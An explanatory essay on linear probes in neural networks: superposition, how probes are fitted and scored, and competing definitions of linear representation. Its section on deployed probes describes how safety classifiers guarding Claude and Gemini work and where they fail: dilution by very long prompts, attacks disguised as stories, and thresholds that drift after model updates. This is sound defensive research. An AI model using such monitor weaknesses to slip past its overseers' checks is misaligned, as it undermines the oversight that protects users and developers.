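# Linear probes, and the difference between representing a feature and being able to read it

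## Activations, features and sparsity

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum estimates some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question or a photograph shows a dog. Probes belong to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies what networks compute internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers trained probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and catalogued the information in networks' activations.

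When a probe succeeds, some weighted sum of the activations tracks the property on the inputs tested. Failure is harder to interpret because the network may carry no trace of the property, or may carry it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. The second case can arise even when the network stores the property in a simple way, by adding a fixed vector to its activations whenever the property is present.

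### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A layer has d neurons, each of which outputs one number for a given input. The list of these d numbers is the layer's activation vector, h. In a layer with two neurons, h might be (0.9, −0.3) for one sentence and (0, 1.2) for another. Layers in large language models have thousands of neurons.

A neuron in the next layer multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For h = (0.9, −0.3), a neuron with weights (2, 1) and constant −0.5 computes 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron with weights (−2, −1) and the same constant computes −1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −2.0, which ReLU turns into 0.

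Before applying its nonlinear function, a neuron does the same arithmetic as a linear probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) note in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a following layer with d₂ neurons amounts to d₂ linear probes. Probes are therefore of interest beyond their use as a measuring tool, because a single neuron in the next layer could in principle extract anything from a layer that a linear probe can.

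Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation vector at each token's position. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often train probes on that total. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "neuron" only where a function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, and call the entries of other vectors, including the residual stream, "dimensions". The distinction doesn't affect the mathematics of probes, so "neuron" can refer to both.

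### Features

Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every input, and they stress that a feature can exist independently of any language model. For example, one feature assigns 1 to a text that is a question and 0 to a text that is not. Another measures how positive a text is, from −1 for a very negative review to 1 for a very positive one. A third gives the year that a text describes, perhaps rescaled to a convenient range. A person could work out all three by reading the text, without using a model.

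A feature's value on an input is the number it assigns to that input. Features 1 to m have values z₁ to z_m, and z is the whole list.

Other researchers use the word "feature" differently. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. This definition suits researchers who reverse-engineer models, but it is awkward for the study of probes. A feature in this sense is inside the model by definition, so nobody can ask whether the model represents it.

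Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, but were dissatisfied because this would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular. Their objection to the broad definition is fair. It includes mixtures and meaningless properties, so a theorem about m features doesn't establish which m properties a real network uses. This is a smaller problem for probing, since anyone who trains a probe has already named the property to look for.

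### The inner product

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

⟨b, h⟩ = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b_d h_d

The dot product of b and h is a weighted sum of the entries of h, with the entries of b as weights. It measures how strongly a probe with weights b responds to the activations h.

The vector b = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its inner product with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Its inner product with (0.8, −0.6) is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and a probe with weights b does not respond to the second one. Its inner product with (1, 0) is 0.6, a partial response. Doubling either vector doubles the inner product, which therefore depends on length as well as angle.

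Inner products also add up, so if the activation vector is twice (0.6, 0.8) plus once (1, 0), the probe returns 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the vector that one feature adds to the activations, with value 2 on this input, and (1, 0) comes from an unrelated feature with value 1. The correct reading is 2, and the extra 0.6 is interference from the other feature. Garg and colleagues write a_i for the vector that feature i adds and b_i for the weights of the probe meant to read it. The inner product ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ is the response of feature i's probe to feature j, ideally 1 when i and j are the same feature and 0 when they differ.

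| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | number of neurons in the layer |
| h | activation vector: the d numbers that the neurons output for one input |
| m | number of features |
| z_i | value of feature i on a given input; z is the list of all m values |
| k | largest number of features with non-zero values on any one input |
| a_i | representation vector: what feature i adds to the activations per unit of its value |
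| b_i | probe vector: the weights with which a linear probe reads feature i |
| ⟨b, h⟩ | inner product of b and h |
| ε | error bound: how far a reading may lie from the true value |
| S | set of inputs on which the error bound has to hold |

Notation varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the number of neurons, but some later authors use d instead of n.

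### Superposition

If every feature had a representation vector orthogonal to all the others, reading them would be easy, because each probe would respond only to its own feature. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal vectors, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It also has to represent topics, tones, grammatical roles, named people and the year a text describes.

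A layer exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. Earlier interpretability researchers had suggested the idea, and Elhage and colleagues gave it its standard treatment. They were partly motivated by the puzzle of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that have no evident connection. Many neurons are like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

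High-dimensional geometry is more accommodating than intuition suggests. Only d vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with d. Liu and colleagues quote a formula for the least overlap that m vectors of length 1 can manage in d dimensions. However one arranges them, some pair has an inner product, ignoring its sign, of at least

√( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

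For fifty thousand vectors in four thousand dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.015, which is small, though a real arrangement may have larger overlaps. A probe that responds to its own feature with strength 1 and to another feature with strength 0.015 works well as long as few other features are active at once. With a thousand other features active at full strength, overlaps of that size could add up to 15 if they all had the same sign, and the reading would be worthless.

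### Sparsity

The idea still works because most features are absent from most inputs. Few tokens in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King, an example from Elhage and colleagues, and few belong to a clause about music. A set of inputs is k-sparse if each input has non-zero values for at most k of the m features. Garg and colleagues assume k-sparsity in their theorems. They justify this by the intuition that a given piece of text expresses only a small fraction of the possible concepts, but they do not measure k in a trained model.

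The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and one neuron. Each feature has the value 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs h = z₁ − z₂. An output of 1 means that only feature 1 is active, and −1 means that only feature 2 is. The neuron outputs 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are, so no readout of h can distinguish these two cases. Suppose the features are active independently of each other. If each is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one input in ten thousand, and an output of 0 almost always means neither. If each is active on half of the inputs, both are active on a quarter of them.

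Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements unaided. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list of feature values into fewer neurons and then rebuild the list, with heavier penalties for errors on the more important features. With five features and two neurons, the outcome depended on sparsity:

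- When features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal vectors and dropped the other three.
- When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite vectors, like the pair in the one-neuron example.
- At 90 per cent it kept all five, with their vectors arranged as a pentagon.

The network rebuilt the list with weighted sums followed by a ReLU. In a similar experiment with twenty features, five neurons and no ReLU, superposition did not appear at any level of sparsity. The network kept the five most important features and ignored the rest. So sparsity alone did not produce superposition in these experiments, and the network also needed a nonlinear step to clean up the readings afterwards.

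Even when features are sparse, the set of possible inputs is large. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a setting with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. If at most three of a thousand features are active at once, there are about 167 million patterns, and a layer in superposition has to distinguish them with fewer than a thousand neurons.

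### The evidence in trained language models

Superposition has been shown in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons prompted the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it, as Shi and colleagues explain with a simple example. Suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the vectors are still orthogonal and there are still only two features for two neurons. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

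There is more direct evidence, but it is limited. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and reported strong superposition in all of them. As Shi and colleagues note, that analysis treats tokens as the features and looks only at the language-model head, which turns activations into scores for the next token. It doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually place their probes. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned vectors, to extract millions of candidate features from single models. But Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Much of the case for superposition therefore still rests on the counting argument that language has far more features than a layer has neurons, and models handle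 language well. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on the assumption that one layer represents all those features at the same time by adding vectors.

Shi and colleagues use a two-part definition of superposition. One part concerns how the representation vectors overlap, and the other concerns whether some readout can recover the values to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that one benefit of storing features as directions is that the next layer can pick them out in a single step. Garg and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as separate claims that each need their own proof. The one-neuron example suggests why. The layer computes h = z₁ − z₂, which is a weighted sum of the features, but the rule for reading feature 1 is "take h if it is positive, and otherwise 0", which is not a weighted sum of the activations. How do features get into a layer's activations,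 and what kind of readout can recover them?

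## How a linear probe is trained and what it returns

A linear probe is the simplest readout to try, since it has only one weight per neuron and perhaps a constant. Researchers fit the weights using inputs for which they already know the feature's value, paired with the activation vectors the network computes for those inputs.

### The procedure

The researcher picks a feature and labels a set of inputs with its values. For the feature "this text is a question", the inputs might be a few thousand texts, each labelled 1 or 0. The choice of labels can determine how accurate the probe is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the experimenters labelled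 the stones "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position. A text of 20 tokens passing through 80 layers produces 1,600 activation vectors, and the probe takes one of them or some combination. For the name of a person or place, researchers often use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the dates of newspaper headlines, and the probes did better on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's last token. Researchers can also average the vectors of all the tokens, which gives one vector per text whatever its length.

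The researcher then runs the network on every input and saves the activation vectors. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe trains. Saving the vectors saves time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through one network but read saved activations from disk at 6,000 images a second.

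After fitting the weights, the researcher tests the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used in the fit. This matters because a probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 weights, and with fewer training inputs than that, it can usually match any labels exactly, including random ones. Researchers also need to split the training and test inputs carefully. For the release dates of songs, films and books, Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works on the same side of the split, because the probe could otherwise have estimated a song's date from the singer's name. Some researchers add control tasks to check how much the probe could have learned by itself.

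Finally, the researcher repeats the whole exercise at other layers, to find out where in the network the feature becomes readable.

### Four ways to fit the weights

For a feature with continuous values, such as a year or a latitude, the usual method is ridge regression. It chooses the probe vector b_i and the constant c that minimise

Σ (z_i − ⟨b_i, h⟩ − c)² + λ‖b_i‖²

The sum runs over the training inputs, and ‖b_i‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on inputs left out of the fit.

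Ridge regression has an exact solution. Subtract the average activation vector from every activation vector, and the average label from every label, so that c drops out. Then stack the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix H and the labels in a column y:

b_i = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, HᵀH has no inverse, and infinitely many probe vectors fit the training data equally well. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible and gives a unique solution with modest weights.

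For a yes/no feature the usual method is logistic regression. It passes the weighted sum through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and treats the result as the probability that the feature is present:

p = σ(⟨b_i, h⟩ + c)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ [z_i log p + (1 − z_i) log(1 − p)]. If the feature is present, a prediction of 0.99 adds 0.01 to this loss and a prediction of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. No formula gives the best weights, so a computer finds them by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the loss. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), this search cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. With more than two classes, each class has its own probe vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

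A probe can treat graded labels as numbers, as ordered steps, or as separate classes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests one probe of each kind for predicting a language learner's level from an essay.

A quicker method for yes/no features is to subtract one class mean from the other. If μ₁ is the average activation vector over the inputs that have the feature, and μ₀ the average over those that lack it, then

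b_i = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe direction b_i can be set to μ₁ − μ₀, the average activations on examples with the feature minus the average on examples without it. This method needs no optimisation and works with few examples, so it is a common choice for a first look. Setting c = −⟨b_i, (μ₁ + μ₀)/2⟩ puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. Suppose μ₁ = (0.9, 0.4) and μ₀ = (0.1, 0.4). Then b_i = (0.8, 0) and c = −0.4, and an input with activations (0.7, 1.5) scores 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.16, a weak positive.

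The difference of means takes no account of how much the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis does:

b_i = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

C is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes, a table of how much each neuron varies and how much each pair of neurons varies together. If the neurons vary independently, each weight is the difference between the neuron's two means divided by its variance. A neuron with a mean difference of 0.8 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a mean difference of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 2. The method is the best possible if both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. Its drawback is that C is large, with over eight million separate numbers for 4,096 neurons. Researchers with limited data therefore add a multiple of I to C, as in ridge regression, or use the difference of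 means instead. The four methods generally return different probe vectors on the same data.

### What the score means

A ridge probe's output is in the same units as its labels. If the labels are years, an output of 1974.3 is an estimate of the year, and subtracting the true year gives the error.

A logistic probe's raw score, ⟨b_i, h⟩ + c, is instead the logarithm of the odds that the feature is present. Scores of 2, 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. If all three inputs are questions, the feature's value is 1 each time, so the raw scores overestimate it by 1, 3 and 7. A text that scores 4 is also not twice as much of a question as one that scores 2. If the probe separates the training inputs perfectly, doubling its weights and constant lowers the loss, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops or how heavily the researcher penalises large weights.

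Applying σ brings the reading back between 0 and 1, but the result is still a probability. It depends on the share of questions in the training set, and it is no longer a weighted sum of the activations. A researcher who wants a linear estimate of the value itself can fit ridge regression to the labels 0 and 1, or rescale a difference-of-means score as

(⟨b_i, h⟩ − ⟨b_i, μ₀⟩) / ‖b_i‖²

which averages 0 over the training inputs without the feature and 1 over those with it. In the example above, the input (0.7, 1.5) gets a reading of 0.75. The averages are right by construction, but a single input can still lie well away from 0 or 1.

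Many applications need only a yes-or-no decision, which researchers get by comparing the score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To summarise a probe without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

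A probe can rank examples well and still make poor decisions at a particular threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes as alarms for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at a threshold set in advance to give 5 per cent false alarms, it missed all 38 positive cases. Thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 per cent on the test data. Gao labels the test insufficient because it had fewer than the 40 positive cases required for drawing conclusions, but missing all 38 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

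### Image models

Alain and Bengio introduced probes to monitor a network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. They mainly studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained one softmax probe on the input and one on the output of each of 16 blocks of layers, each to predict the photograph's class. The early blocks output hundreds of thousands of numbers, so Alain and Bengio averaged these over positions in the image to keep the probes manageable.

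A probe on the raw image was wrong 99 per cent of the time. After the first block the error was 94 per cent, after the eighth 77 per cent, and after the last 31 per cent. The error fell at every step but one. Part of the improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs, since the averaging left 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six consecutive blocks where every probe had 1,024 inputs.

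Alain and Bengio concluded from this result that the layers change the form of the information so that a weighted sum can pick out the class at the end. Everything needed to name the class is already in the pixels, and the layers can't add information about the photograph because each one computes its output from the previous layer's output alone.

A second experiment shows that a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. On images of handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had an error of about 8 per cent. When Alain and Bengio passed the images through an untrained network with random weights, the error fell to 2 per cent, with most of the gain at the first ReLU. Random nonlinear functions of the pixels were enough to make the digits easier to separate.

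Probes can reveal faults that don't show up in a network's overall error rate. In one experiment, researchers built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned its task, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

### Places and dates

Most early probes predicted classes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether probes could also predict continuous quantities from a language model's activations. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Meta's open Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token, and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude or a date from it.

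They measured success by R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. The table gives results on held-out names, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. The last column is for a nonlinear readout, a small network with 256 neurons.

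| Names, and what the probe predicts | Number of names | Linear probe, 7 billion parameters | Linear probe, 70 billion | Small network, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, coordinates | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States, coordinates | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City, coordinates | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
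| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the typical error is about 30 per cent of the typical distance from the average. For New York City the figure is 80 per cent. R² is an average over the test set, so the error for any one name can be larger. On the larger model, the small network did hardly better than the linear probe, and for New York it did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

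Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. If the activations contained only a yes/no feature for each country, a probe could give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and would place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the labels, not the model. To test this, they trained probes with whole countries left out. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location, so that 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving a country out raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction, but not in the right place. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark called the evidence weak, and noted that a hierarchy of regional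 yes/no features could still explain the maps.

Later researchers have questioned where the coordinates come from. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Many ordinary words are more similar to the names of places in one part of the world than another, and a single word's similarity to place names can correlate with the places' latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. A probe can therefore find a rough map in the way people use words, without any computation by a language model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory for this, including a proof that statistics of which words occur together can make years and coordinates linearly decodable. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order even after the researchers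 deleted all counts of months occurring near other months from the Wikipedia data. These findings don't contradict the R² values, but they weaken the inference from a readable map to a model of the world.

Other work studies the shape of the representation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT2-small, an early language model, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost exact chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and fits curved representations of time and space in the smallest Llama-2 model. A linear probe can read a position along a gentle curve quite well, but closed loops are harder. For example, longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are 2 degrees apart on the globe but 358 degrees apart as labels.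 In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), predictions of longitude fitted better when the analysis treated it as a circle. One remedy is to train separate linear probes for the sine and cosine of the longitude, then compute the angle from the two.

Two studies tested whether models use this information. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the output of a single date-sensitive neuron at different values, and the model's guess at a work's decade changed. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered spatial representations in two other language models, which changed the models' performance on a geographical task.

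### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies now use probes to screen requests to their models. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

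A system built at Anthropic guards the company's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses a linear probe to score each exchange while the model is still writing. This complicates training because the label applies to the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open harmlessly. Anthropic therefore averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gave the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in the loss, so that the probe could give a harmless opening a low score.

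When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language-model classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month's trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the system refused 0.05 per cent. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in refusal, so a probe working alone would need a far higher threshold. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a language-model classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. Paid testers made some 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

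Long inputs are a problem for simpler probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team's basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. They trained it without very long prompts and chose a threshold that treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They tested it on short attacks, of under 10,000 tokens, and on attacks buried in huge bodies of code. Harmless long prompts made in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

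| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Redesigned nonlinear probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

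The averaging probe missed almost every long attack. A request of 500 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 1,800 to the average, so the surrounding code determines almost all of it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had described this weakness and proposed taking the highest value of a running average instead. That catches the long attacks, as the second row of the table confirms, but a long prompt has many more places where a harmless passage can score highly by chance.

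The redesigned probe first passes each token's activations through a small network, then computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It handled long prompts well even though Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter ones. Another nonlinear probe, which they trained directly on long prompts, missed only 1.34 per cent of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

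The redesigned probe had about the same total error as the prompted language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice the 21 per cent that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to a language model gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind drew on these findings for the probes it has since deployed in Gemini.

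A probe's threshold can also become outdated when a developer updates the model it reads. In the experiments in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), harmless updates barely changed a fixed probe's AUROC but shifted its false-alarm rate. Checking the AUROC after each update missed most of the failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, on a trusted set of harmless prompts, caught most of the damaging updates.

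## Linear representation as a claim about how activations are built

The simplest account of how features get into a layer's activations is addition. Each feature has a fixed vector, and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value on the input. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation:

f(input) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az

Here f(input) is the activation vector h, and z is the list of feature values. A is a table of numbers with d rows and m columns, and its column i is the representation vector a_i. Az is shorthand for the sum of the vectors a_i, each multiplied by its feature value z_i.

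Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: whether a text is a question, whether it is in French, and how many dogs it mentions. The features' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An English question that mentions two dogs has feature values z = (1, 0, 2), so its activation vector is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

This equation is a strong claim about the network. A is the same for every input, so one more dog always moves the activations by (0.6, 0.8), whatever the language. The activations also depend only on z, so two texts with the same feature values must have identical activations. In a real layer, this requires either a very long list of features or allowing some remainder.

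Elhage and colleagues think features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They use "linear" only for the step from feature values to activations.

The equation also puts no conditions on the columns of A, so reading features back requires further assumptions. For example, if a₁ and a₂ are both (1, 0), the layer represents both features linearly, but its activations contain only the sum z₁ + z₂, and no readout of any kind can separate z₁ from z₂.

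If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, the equation implies that the difference between their vectors is a multiple of the gender vector, and "man" and "woman" should differ in the same direction. Researchers tested this without a probe by using vector arithmetic to complete analogies in GloVe, a set of static word vectors. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe scored 75 per cent on early analogy tests but under 30 per cent on a larger benchmark, so the additive pattern held much better for some relations than for others.

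### Other claims with the same name

Lee and colleagues found 16 papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. These papers do not all make the same claim. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects, including differences between activations, probes, sums of feature vectors, and subspaces.

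Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in machine learning, usually in the short form "features as directions". Their formula is the same sum as Az. The short form is looser than the formula because it would also cover a network that moves its activations along a fixed direction by the square of a feature's value.

Smith (2024) pointed out that the short form could mean two things. In the strong version, networks represent all their features as linear directions, and in the weak version they represent some of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". It is also hard to state. For a single feature one might write

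f(input) = z_i a_i + r(input)

where r is everything else in the activations. But any vector a_i satisfies this if r can be whatever is left over. The claim has content only if r stays the same when feature i alone changes.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three versions, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one concept:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the members of each pair all lie along one direction.
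- **Measurement:** a linear probe can measure the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output.

The subspace version follows from f(input) = Az if the members of each pair differ in only one feature. The measurement version is about readouts, and the intervention version is about what the model does with its activations.

Park and colleagues connected the three at a model's last layer, where the mathematics is simple. The model has a vector u for each possible next token, and the token's score is the inner product of u with h. When softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

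log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = ⟨u_queen − u_king, h⟩

The difference between two token vectors is a probe for which of the two tokens the model gives a higher probability. To compare token vectors with activations, Park and colleagues used the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that puts both kinds of vector in a shared space without changing the model's output probabilities.

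This derivation applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, but researchers usually place probes earlier. For a more general link, they point out that adding αv to the activations changes the reading ⟨v, h⟩ by α‖v‖². This is true of any vector v, including a random one, so it doesn't establish whether the reading matched the feature's value in the first place.

Lee and colleagues also propose their own definition. For a given model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs, they call the feature "linearly represented" if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts its value with an average loss below a chosen tolerance. Garg and colleagues would call this linear accessibility, because it restricts only the readout, not how the network builds its activations. A feature can be linearly represented in Lee and colleagues' sense but not in Garg and colleagues',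 or the reverse.

The single neuron described earlier, which outputs h = z₁ − z₂, satisfies f(input) = Az exactly, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. But if each feature is independently active on half of the inputs, no readout of feature 1 can be correct on more than 75 per cent of inputs, because an output of 0 is equally likely to mean that both features are active or that neither is. The neuron therefore represents feature 1 linearly by Garg and colleagues' definition, but not by Lee and colleagues' unless the tolerance is very large.

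Suppose a layer with two neurons outputs h = (z, z²). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads z perfectly, so z passes Lee and colleagues' test. But h is (1, 1) when z is 1 and (2, 4) when z is 2. These are not multiples of one fixed vector, so f(input) = Az is false with z as the only feature.

The proposed definition is practical because researchers can test it on one feature at a time, but they must choose the tolerance carefully. If a feature is present on one input in a thousand, a probe with all its weights set to zero can output "absent" every time and be right on 99.9 per cent of inputs.

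### Circles, magnitudes and a helix

Lee and colleagues cite several findings as counterexamples to the strong version. In each case, whether the equation fails depends on which features it includes.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models including GPT2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. An idealised version puts day n, numbered from 0 to 6, at

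h = cos(2πn/7) u + sin(2πn/7) v

where u and v are orthogonal vectors of length 1. If the only feature is the day's number, the equation fails, because multiples of one vector lie on a straight line. If the features are the cosine and the sine, the equation holds exactly. Yao and colleagues accordingly treat the circle as a linear feature with two dimensions.

Seven yes/no features, one for each day of the week, also work. Each gets a vector pointing to its own place on the circle, so the layer holds seven features in two dimensions. These features are more natural than a cosine and a sine, but their vectors overlap heavily. A probe along Tuesday's vector that returns 1 for Tuesday also returns 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday.

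Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time while updating a single activation vector. These networks stored a token's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. In a simplified example, "cat" adds a vector c if it comes first, 0.1c if second and 0.01c if third. The equation fails if "the sequence contains cat" and "position" are separate features, because the network multiplies the two instead of adding them. It holds if each token at each position has its own yes/no feature, with the vectors c, 0.1c and 0.01c for "cat".

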